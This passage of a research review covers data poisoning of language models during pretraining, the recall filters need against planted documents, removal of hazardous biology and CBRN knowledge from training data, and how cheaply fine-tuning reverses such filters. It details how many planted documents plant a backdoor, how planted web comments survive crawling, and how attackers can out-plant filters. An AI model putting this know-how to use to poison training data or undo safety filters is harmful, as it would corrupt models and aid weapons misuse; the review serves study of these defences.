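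They also added two kinds of artificial junk. One was word-like strings of random letters, drawn from an invented vocabulary of 10,000. The other was extra Common Crawl pages with each page's words shuffled.

The random strings hurt small models, but did less harm as the models grew. Adding a small amount, 20% of the sample's size, even improved the results slightly. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the strings may have kept the model from overfitting its limited data.

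The shuffled pages were more useful. At 330 million parameters, models trained with them overtook the model trained on the sample alone after about 11 billion tokens. The exception was the model given the most shuffled text, eight times as much as normal text, which was still improving when the researchers stopped training. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris" near each other, so a model can learn that the two are connected.

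These models were trained on far more junk than any attacker planted in the poisoning experiments. Shuffled text eight times the size of the sample is about 5.4 billion tokens, nearly 13,000 times the 420,000 that were enough to plant a backdoor.

### Extrapolating to the whole crawl

Developers have much larger collections than 670 million tokens, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison on samples of up to 10 billion. For each sample, they looked for the point in training at which a model trained on unfiltered text overtook one trained on text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules. At one billion parameters, the unfiltered model pulled ahead after about one pass over the smallest sample, three over two billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. At 80 million parameters, it never did so on the largest sample.

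Mohri and colleagues then estimated the computation needed to reach the crossover for the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl in the DataComp-LM pool. They made one estimate with the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed at 600 to 1, and another with the number of passes over the data fixed at four. Both came to about 10³⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP), roughly 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ or so that they give for the largest current pretraining runs. They cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

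The straight lines behind this estimate fit the measurements very well, but the estimate extrapolates them from 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion, a factor of 24,000. Using 10³⁰ FLOP for four passes over the full pool also implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The estimate compares unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb, so it doesn't show when unfiltered text would beat a stronger quality filter. Mohri and colleagues tested neither post-training nor mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is limited.

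### When more data does harm

Mohri and colleagues still expect some data to be harmful. For example, they expect a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough to learn the wrong capital. In statistical terms, a false statement attaches a wrong answer to an ordinary input, whereas random junk adds unusual inputs.

They argue that Common Crawl contains little text of the second kind. For questions from four subjects in MMLU, a knowledge test, they found pages with matching keywords and asked GPT-5-mini to judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Most pages did neither. In medical genetics there were on average 2.80 supporting pages and 0.23 contradicting ones, and in world religions the figures were 5.89 and zero. The check was brief and relied on one model's judgment. It also measured the errors that people happen to publish, to which an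 attacker could add more.

Shuffled text also made predictions worse at the start of a document, where the model has no earlier words to indicate whether the text is in order. When Mohri and colleagues measured only the first few tokens, the advantage of the shuffled data disappeared.

They offer a mathematical explanation for why a large model can tolerate junk. In a simplified linear model, each kind of text is a separate task, and the inputs of different tasks don't overlap. The model can represent r independent patterns. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure the strength of the patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest, the lowest achievable error is

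error = unavoidable noise + the sum of σⱼ² for all j greater than r

Suppose three patterns have strengths 3, 2 and 1. A model with room for two drops the weakest, which adds 1² = 1 to its error. A model with room for three can learn them all, so a junk pattern doesn't displace a useful one. This holds only when the patterns have separate inputs. True and false statements about France's capital share the same input, so they conflict even in a model with more capacity.

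### Count against share

An appendix to the same paper proposes a second model, which covers this conflict. It treats the probability of an answer y to a prompt x as a weighted share of the training examples:

P(y | x) = total similarity to x of the examples with answer y ÷ total similarity to x of all examples

The following example uses invented numbers and simplifies the rule further by counting each document as either relevant to the prompt or not. An attacker plants 250 documents in every case.

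| Prompt contains | Relevant clean documents | Planted share | Planted share if the clean corpus is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up trigger | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| An obscure subject | 50 | 83% | 33% |
| A common subject | 100,000 | 0.25% | 0.025% |

If a trigger never occurs in clean text, the planted documents are the only evidence about it, however large the corpus is. This would explain why 250 documents worked equally well in corpora of 12 billion and 260 billion tokens. A false claim about a common subject has to compete with everything else written about that subject, so the attacker may need to plant more documents as the corpus grows. Random strings have almost no similarity to any real prompt, so they barely affect the model's answers.

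The counting rule is incomplete because a model also has to train on a pattern enough times to learn it. Under the rule alone, a single planted document would be enough for a new trigger, but 100 were too few in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

There is strong evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data when planting a backdoor tied to a trigger, but this evidence doesn't extend to false beliefs. Souly and colleagues and *SilentCall* varied number and share separately, and both found that number determined whether the backdoor took hold. Zhang and colleagues tested false beliefs at only one share, 0.1%, and the 40,000-article estimate by Alber and colleagues is based on the assumption that share matters.

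Their vaccine results only partly fit the counting rule. When the planted share is small, ten times as much misinformation should have close to ten times the effect, but the share of harmful answers rose only from over 7% to over 10%. Unless an unpoisoned model already gave nearly as many harmful answers, the effect grew much more slowly than the amount of misinformation. The relevant share is also hard to determine because it depends on how much clean text discusses the subject. If one token in 1,000 of the corpus were about vaccines, the million planted tokens would be about 1% of the vaccine text, a thousand times their share of the whole corpus.

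### The recall a filter would need

If an attacker plants N documents and a filter has recall R, then N × (1 − R) of them remain. To leave fewer than 250,

R > 1 − 250/N

This formula does not include the size of the corpus. The denial-of-service backdoor needs somewhere between 100 and 250 planted documents to work, so a cautious developer might aim to leave no more than 100.

| Documents planted | Recall to leave fewer than 250 | Recall to leave at most 100 |
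|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.75% | 99.9% |

An attacker who expects to lose documents can plant more. If a filter catches 90% of planted documents, the attacker must plant 2,500 for 250 to survive, and if it catches 99%, the attacker must plant 25,000. A filter can therefore make an attack harder even if it can't rule one out. Filters built for other purposes have the same effect. Graf and colleagues measured a survival rate of 5.5% for pages with planted comments, and at that rate an attacker would need about 4,500 planted pages for 250 to survive. If the pipeline then repeated high-scoring pages seven times, as in the Olmo 3 example, 36 distinct survivors would fill 252 places in the training set, though repeated copies may have less effect than different documents.

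Average recall can also be misleading. Documents from one attacker may share a style or a template, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. If ten attackers each plant 1,000 documents and the filter catches every document from nine of them but none from the tenth, its recall is 90%, but all 1,000 of the tenth attacker's documents stay in the training data.

Recall will also vary with the type of attack. Zhang and colleagues expect that perplexity filters might catch denial-of-service poison, because it contains gibberish, and that toxicity filters might catch some of the jailbreak examples. They think context-extraction and belief-manipulation documents would get past most filters because they are written in ordinary English. Souly and colleagues put their poison directly into the training data, so their figure of 250 counts only documents that get past every filter. They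 also cite Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), who taught a model responses to chosen prompts without ever including those responses in its training data, so a filter that searches for the unwanted responses would find nothing to remove.

For a false claim about a common subject, the filter's effect on clean text also matters. Mohri and colleagues show that, in their second model, filtering improves an answer only if it keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong examples than of the right ones. Suppose 250 planted documents compete with 10,000 accurate ones, making 2.4% of the relevant text false. A strict quality filter keeps 2% of the accurate pages and 4% of the planted ones, because the attacker writes well. That leaves ten planted documents, probably too few for a backdoor, but only 200 accurate ones, so the false share doubles to 4.8%.

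The same 250 documents can still plant a backdoor in a model trained on a larger corpus, but a dataset-level detector has to find them among more clean documents.

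## Removing dangerous knowledge before training, 2025 to 2026

A model trained on text that teaches something dangerous, such as how to make a weapon, could explain it to anyone who asks. Developers usually address this risk after pretraining, by training the model to refuse and by screening requests and answers. Since 2025, several teams have tried to keep models from learning the material by removing it from the pretraining data. Filters are more likely to catch this material than poisoned examples, because its subject is apparent from the text and most of its authors are not trying to evade a filter.

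Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argues that safeguards added after pretraining are plausible only where people use a model through an interface its developer monitors. Someone who has the weights can often undo those safeguards in a few hundred training steps.

### A term list, then a classifier

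O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models ignorant of "biothreat proxy knowledge". This is published and fairly harmless biology that lies close to knowledge someone might misuse. A benchmark called WMDP-Bio tests it with multiple-choice questions, and a companion collection of 24,453 documents covers the same subjects. The filter works in four steps:

1. The language model Llama 3.3 extracts key terms from the companion documents to make a blocklist.
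2. A program searches every training document for those terms and passes any document with fewer than two of them.
3. A small trained classifier, ModernBERT-Large, scores the rest. The researchers had fine-tuned it on 198,184 documents, including ordinary biology that experts had labelled, so that it could learn the difference.
4. The pipeline drops a document if its score is above the threshold.

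An article on hospital hygiene might contain "pathogen" and another listed term. The search would flag it, and the classifier would probably keep it.

The search cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents, so the classifier processed only about one in twelve. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train a model. If flagged documents are about as long as others, running it on every document would have taken roughly 10%.

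The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by a final phase of 50 billion tokens with more instructive and specialised material. They compared two filters with no filter:

| Model | Removed from main web text | Removed from final phase |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | nothing | nothing |
| Strong filter | 8.42% of documents, by term list alone | 9.36%, by term list alone |
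| Weak filter | 8.42%, by term list alone | 4.96%, by term list and classifier |

Neither filtered model used the classifier on the main web text, because the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In the final phase, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents the term list had flagged, so the term list probably removed a good deal of harmless text from the main corpus too.

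### What the filtered models knew

A model can score 46% on the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer, when random guessing should score 25%. To reduce such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that never shows the options together and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each answer.

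On the harder version, the filtered models scored at about chance. They showed more knowledge on the multiple-choice version, though still less than the unfiltered model. They showed no loss on general tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes dangerous text. Circuit breaking was slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and filtering on the harder version. The difference was larger after further training. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions did not change.

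O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on the companion documents for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. They acknowledge that these tests cover only their own attacks, and that a better attack might need less training.

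The filter's blocklist came from the benchmark's companion collection, so it targeted the subjects on the test very closely, an advantage that a real filter might lack. A developer who wants to remove real weapons knowledge first has to decide what counts as weapons knowledge, which the researchers did not attempt.

Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. To test this, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from abstracts in the companion collection that were easy to answer with the abstract but hard without it. The filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

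The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the companion documents with errors, then mixed the results into the final phase of pretraining. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised scores on the test. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

### Knowledge and tendencies

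These results seem to conflict with some studies of toxic text, which found that models became safer when developers kept or rewrote harmful pages. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from Maini and colleagues' toxicity study and found that the filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

These results suggest that the two kinds of filter remove different things. Rudeness and willingness to help with a harmful request are tendencies that a model can show without knowing any particular fact. A laboratory method is specific, and a model can learn it only from the few documents that describe it. If so, deleting those documents removes the knowledge, while deleting rude pages may leave the tendency in place. This hypothesis fits the results so far, but nobody in these studies tested it by filtering both kinds of text from the same corpus.

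### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

The same month, a team at Anthropic published an experiment on a wider range of subjects. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, looked for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They compared five types of classifier:

| Classifier | How it judges a document |
|---|---|
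| Prompted model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet checks the text against written rules |
| Fine-tuned model | A much smaller model has learned from labelled examples |
| Holdout loss | The text is much less surprising to a model specialised in harmful material than to an ordinary one |
| fastText | Learned weights for words and word pairs |
| Named entities | How densely listed names occur in the text |

No labelled documents were available to test the classifiers, so Claude wrote two sets, one from harmless science questions and the other from questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The prompted classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96, and a small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the small model scanned it instead.

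The team also tried adding the prompted model as a second step. The combination looked promising on the test documents, but a model pretrained on the resulting data did slightly better on the CBRN questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers think real web pages may differ too much from the ones Claude wrote. A classifier can therefore score very well on its developer's test set and still be a poor filter, even for content that nobody has tried to hide.

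The final filter used the fine-tuned classifier alone. At a threshold of 0.939, it reduced accuracy on the CBRN questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the researchers express this as a share of the model's lead over chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

After filtering, two-thirds of a small lead remained. At this threshold, the team found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary science. Other thresholds gave different trade-offs, and filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance on ordinary chemistry and biology.

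Chen and colleagues at Anthropic kept the comparison fair by drawing the filtered set from a larger pool, so both models trained on the same number of examples. They describe the model only as medium-sized and do not report what share of the data they removed, so it is hard to tell why their effect was smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found. They left fine-tuning attacks to future work.

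### Filtering single tokens

Both teams removed whole documents, which can discard a lot of useful text and miss a few dangerous sentences in documents about other subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from short quotations. They therefore filtered individual tokens.

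They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, since their models were too small to show any real dangerous ability. The aim was to remove medicine and keep biology. Nobody had labelled medical text token by token, so they produced the labels in stages:

1. They took a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features that each respond to a particular kind of text. This one was made for Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google.
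2. Language models described the features and picked out the medical ones, about 600 in all.
3. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of those features far more strongly than average.
4. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them, so that all of "insert the catheter" became medical and not just "catheter".
5. A much smaller classifier learned from these labels and scanned the whole corpus. It reads the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program.

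Suppose a travel diary includes the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and told me about her village." A document filter has to keep or delete the whole diary. Loss masking leaves the whole sentence in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict "inserted the catheter". Token removal also replaces those three words with a marker, so they never enter the model's input. Masking keeps the sentence readable, but the model can still learn something from medical words as context for the words that follow.

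Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. Token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering for the same damage to medicine. They summarise the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text

After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models.

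The figure of 7,000 is probably rough. The researchers increased training data in proportion to model size, so computation grew with about the square of the size. Their smallest model used roughly 1/870 as much computation as their largest. The equivalent unfiltered model would be smaller than any they trained, so the figure seems to come from extending a trend line. It also measures how well the model predicts text, not how much help it could give.

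Question-answering tests were a more direct check. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical examination questions and about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly lowered the biology scores. The token-filtered models also gave far fewer correct answers to common health questions. The reported drop is tenfold in one part of the paper and up to twentyfold in another. Some answers were gibberish, and others were fluent but wrong, including one that listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips.

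Rathi and Radford compared how well filtering and RMU, a method for making a trained model "unlearn" a subject, withstand fine-tuning attacks. For the largest model, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took three times as many, and undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering's advantage was much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found over circuit breaking, though the studies differed in their subjects, safeguards and definitions of a successful attack.

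### Imperfect labels

The classifier disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random. If the classifier is right with probability a, and each decision then flips with probability r, the new error rate is

error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

If a filter is 89% accurate, flipping one in ten of its decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Even small increases like this made filtering much less effective, and further errors mattered less once the rate was high.

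A lower filtering threshold can partly make up for bad labels. It removes nearly all the medical text and some of the other text, but a large enough model can relearn the lost general material from what remains. The researchers showed this by filtering increasing shares of the tokens with their good classifier. As the share rose, the models' medical ability fell further relative to their other abilities, but those abilities also got worse. Tolerating bad labels therefore depends on having enough data and computing power to make up for the lost text.

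Token-level filtering doesn't require token-level labels. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. A strong token classifier trained on a weaker one's labels could also become more accurate than the weaker one, which the document classifiers could not do. This would help in subjects where experts are scarce, although medicine is a large, well-documented field and a narrow weapons topic may be harder to label.

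### Protein language models

Protein language models learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from sentences. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. Wei, Siegel and Henderson explain in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that developers rely on filtering to prevent misuse of open biology models such as Evo 2. How long this protection lasts was largely untested until Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein language models with and without viral proteins in the training data for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

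The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 315 billion tokens. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. As with medicine, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for predicting the effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with laboratory results. On non-viral proteins, the two gains were almost identical.

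Filtering affected virus families unevenly. For the largest filtered model, one family accounted for about 78% of the loss in predicting viral sequences, and it was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions had worsened. An average over all viruses can therefore hide how little a filter has achieved for most of them.

Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed sequences until they predicted viral proteins as well as the unfiltered models did.

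| Parameters | Computation to restore viral prediction |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs |

Repairing the largest model cost between $47 and $79 in rented computing time. Pretraining it took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, so the repair needed less than half a percent of that. The repair slightly worsened predictions for non-viral proteins but improved those for viral proteins by far more.

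Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of pretraining needed for recovery grew with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford found that it shrank. One reason may be that Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more. With only one study of each kind, it is unclear which pattern would hold for much larger models.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. They treat 10,000 training steps as enough to restore the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant up to that point. The estimate assumes that the 17 hours of computing reported for the attacks covered all four runs. If each run took 17 hours, a single run would cost about $170 at the same rate. Either way, filtering raises the computing cost of an attack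 from almost nothing to an amount most people could afford.

### What laboratories disclose

According to the *gpt-oss* model card, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for these open-weight models for harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and reused the CBRN filters it had made for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), an OpenAI paper on the same models, adds that the company cut several biology-related datasets to about half their usual weight in the training mixture. Halving a dataset's weight makes its subject rarer in training, but can still leave the model plenty of material to learn from.

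In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic lists deduplication and classification among its data-cleaning methods. Nearly every curation pipeline includes both, so this gives little idea of what the company removed.

A 2025 review by O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had filtered, how, how much, or how they had judged the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, made the same complaint in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). She called the companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining and attributed this to competition and worries about copyright.

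In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* said the company was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as having "High" capability in biological and chemical risk and had added safeguards to match. The rating applies to the finished models, so it doesn't settle whether the filters work. Whatever filtering OpenAI did beforehand, it was not relying on missing knowledge to keep the models below that level.

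To verify a laboratory's filter, an outsider would need its error rates on real web pages and a comparison between models trained with and without it. Chen and colleagues provided such a comparison for a medium-sized research model. Doing the same for a flagship model would require pretraining it twice, so a developer would probably have to compare smaller models and assume that the result holds for the larger one.

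### The cost to legitimate science

A common objection to filtering is that biology and chemistry that might help a weapon-maker also help doctors, vaccine researchers and students. A narrow filter may leave most of the dangerous ability in place, because a capable model can fill gaps from general science, while a broad filter makes the model less useful to scientists. The experiments give this objection some support. Anthropic's filter reduced CBRN accuracy by only 2.9 points at the threshold it chose, and stricter settings risked reducing the model's knowledge of ordinary science first.

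O'Brien and colleagues found no such loss on standard tests, even when they filtered with a crude term list that removed more than 8% of documents. But their models performed well below the best models of their size, and textbook questions would not show whether filtering had made the models less useful to a working researcher. O'Brien's team acknowledges that removing so much text may have effects that benchmarks miss. The gap between token and document filtering suggests that better classifiers should reduce the loss, but they can't help when the same fact has both good and bad uses.

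Another answer, suggested by Rathi and Radford, is to offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. They found that a filtered model learns the missing subject quickly at first, so a developer could add it back without pretraining again. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping one filtered model and giving trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge, which the model can use when it is included in the prompt.

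Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a third option, developed with AE Studio, a research company. The method, called GRAM, adds a separate group of neurons to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology text, only the virology neurons change. The developer can later delete or keep each group, so with four subjects, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model.

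In models with up to five billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering the subject out from the start, including in resisting fine-tuning. The tests measured text prediction, not practical tasks, and Anthropic had not used GRAM in any production model. The method still depends on a classifier to sort the training text by subject, much as a filter does. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either method to separate.

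### Regaining the knowledge

The protein study shows how little computing power an attacker needs to reverse a filter. Defenders of filtering reply that finding the right data is harder. O'Brien and colleagues report that the developers of WMDP spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and they expect a collection of truly dangerous material to be harder still to assemble. They also concede that nobody knows how good such a collection has to be. This argument is less reassuring for the protein models, because Maiwald and colleagues reversed the filter simply by using the sequences they had removed.

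Web search is a simpler way for a model to recover what the filter removed, and *Deep Ignorance* showed that a filtered model can use a page containing that information. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with a search tool could find the page without the model, so the model adds little. This is convincing for isolated facts but less so for a long technical task, where much of a model's value lies in explaining, combining and correcting what a person finds.

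Rathi and Radford say filtering can also make models that run on a developer's own servers easier to monitor. A model without the dangerous knowledge has to work it out or look it up, which leaves more written evidence for a monitoring program to catch. They also say filtering may stop improving with scale, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

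Kyle O'Brien, one of the lead researchers on *Deep Ignorance*, has since warned against relying on filtering alone for open-weight models. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, he writes that it is insufficient for the two reasons his own experiments showed, and that he worries companies treat it as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve. He wants open-weight developers to invest in methods that stop a model both from learning the dangerous material and from reasoning about it when a user supplies it.

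### The same tools for censorship

A filter that can remove virology from training data can also remove accounts of a massacre. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that safety methods can be used for whatever goals their controllers choose, and that governments and large AI companies can use them to suppress facts or opinions. They rate pretraining filters as the hardest of these methods to misuse, since they require enormous computing power and control of the training pipeline, but also as having the deepest effect. Even a user who can talk a model out of a refusal can't get it to recall information that was left out of its training data.

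They write that term lists work well for erasing particular events, while trained classifiers can remove broader viewpoints and are becoming easier to build. They cite press reports that Chinese AI companies filter politically "problematic" material from training data and keep lists of sensitive keywords, and that the Communist Party's newspaper was building a corpus of approved text. Censorship can also spread when developers don't filter for it themselves. Several studies they cite found that Western models censor their output when prompted in Simplified Chinese, apparently because the available text in that language is already censored.

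The objection doesn't depend on the new research, because a government that controls its companies could already remove subjects from training data with keyword lists. The 2025 and 2026 studies add evidence that such removal can be precise, take little compute and leave a model's other abilities intact, which would make it hard for users to notice. Filtering's weaknesses also limit censors, since anyone with an open-weight model could restore a banned subject by fine-tuning or put a banned article in the prompt. These workarounds may not help people who can only use an approved chatbot, because they don't have the weights and may not have the article.

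Ball and Hackemann call for competition between many models, audits that can verify what a model has been aligned to, public education, and more thought from researchers about misuse, but not for an end to alignment research. Filters for dangerous knowledge are especially hard to audit, because an auditor needs the term list and the removed documents to tell a weapons filter from a political one, and publishing them would give readers a guide to the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but withheld the filtered pretraining data as a precaution, even though it concerned only proxy knowledge.

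## Planted text traced through the filters in use, 2026

In most experiments on poisoned pretraining data, researchers add the poison directly to the training set. An attacker on the open web can only publish text and hope that a crawler copies it and the filters keep it. Two studies from 2026 measured how often that might happen. One simulated planted comments on ordinary websites, and the other followed the output of tools that opponents of AI already run.

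### The HalfLife estimate

Graf and colleagues chose comments because people can post them on sites they don't own. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the comment got through the stage before:

P(included) = P(page accepts the comment) × P(text extraction keeps it) × P(filters keep the page)

| Stage | How the researchers measured it | Probability |
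|---|---|---|
| Page accepts the comment | Looked for comments on 181,857 Common Crawl pages | 3.4% |
| Extraction keeps it | Replaced real comments with planted ones in stored copies, then extracted the text | 71.9% |
| Filters keep the page | Ran the heuristic, language and quality filters for Dolma 3 | 5.5% |

The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%. An attempt to plant a comment on a page picked at random from the crawl would have about one chance in 750 of getting the comment into the corpus.

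Halving any one factor halves the result, to about 0.07%, whether half the sites close their comment sections, the extractor keeps half as many comments, or the filters keep half as many of these pages. Stricter filters, however, would also remove ordinary pages. At 0.13%, an attacker who wanted 250 planted pages in the corpus, enough for a simple backdoor in the 2025 experiments, would have to try about 190,000 random pages. Halving the rate would raise that to about 370,000.

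But an attacker can choose pages that accept comments. On those pages, the other two factors give each planted comment a 4% chance of inclusion, so about 6,300 comments would be enough for 250 to survive. The first factor is therefore a better measure of how much of the web an attacker could reach than of how difficult a small attack would be.

That factor is also probably too high. The researchers detected comments on 3.4% of pages, but a page can display old comments without accepting new ones from strangers. In their breakdown by platform, only about 23% of the pages with comments had a form that people could use without an account. Counting only those pages would cut the final estimate to about 0.03%. An attacker could register accounts, but spam filters and human moderators would stop some comments. The researchers couldn't see those protections in stored copies of pages, and they tested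 posting only on private copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). The comparison is loose because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's share is of the documents left after filtering. It also assumes that somebody plants a comment on every page with a comment section.

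The researchers also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters. The revisions didn't significantly increase the share of comments that survived filtering, which fits the small difference between planted and natural comments in the main test.

### Advertisements and rewritten pages

The researchers applied the same method to advertisements that networks place on web pages automatically. The advertisements failed at the second stage, though they might seem a better route than comments because an advertiser can reach many sites without asking each owner.

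Common Crawl saves a page's code without running its scripts, and advertisements normally load only when a browser runs those scripts. Among more than one million advertising slots in Common Crawl, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and the researchers found no text advertisements. They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser. Most slots filled, but three-quarters held a separate frame whose contents the browser keeps apart from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained text, but it was all either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray program code, and none of it was written by an advertiser.

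Because the second factor is practically zero, the product is too, however many pages carry advertisements. The test left out sponsored articles and other advertisements that a site's owner approves, so it doesn't rule those out.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had passed the quality filters, using GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

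| Planted text | Pages on which it survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Gibberish answers after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Trigger for harmful answers | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

When a model rewrites a page, it turns strange strings into normal sentences or leaves them out, but a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning of a plainly stated opinion. The harmful answers remained on 70% of pages even though their trigger rarely did, so rewriting may break a backdoor and still leave objectionable text behind.

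### What the comments taught models

Graf and colleagues tested whether surviving comments would affect a model by pretraining models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3 with planted passages mixed in. The passages favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The researchers wrote 60 questions and answers for each pair of companies, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped.

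They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples, using supervised learning. The next table shows how many percentage points higher the preference was than in an unpoisoned model of the same size, for two shares of planted tokens. Unpoisoned models scored between 51% and 57%, where 50% means no preference.

| Parameters | Before, 0.001% planted | Before, 0.1% planted | After, 0.001% planted | After, 0.1% planted |
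|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The models clearly learned the planted opinions in pretraining. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the larger dose's effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundred times as much poison made almost no difference after fine-tuning. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, gains of two or three points could be noise.

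These results are more reassuring than those of Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), who found a consistent bias after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different pretraining and post-training data, so it isn't clear which result would hold for a large commercial model.

The scores before fine-tuning also help with a question that the backdoor experiments left open, whether the number or the share of planted examples matters for false beliefs. Each model read about 40 tokens per parameter, which makes it possible to compare models that saw similar amounts of poison:

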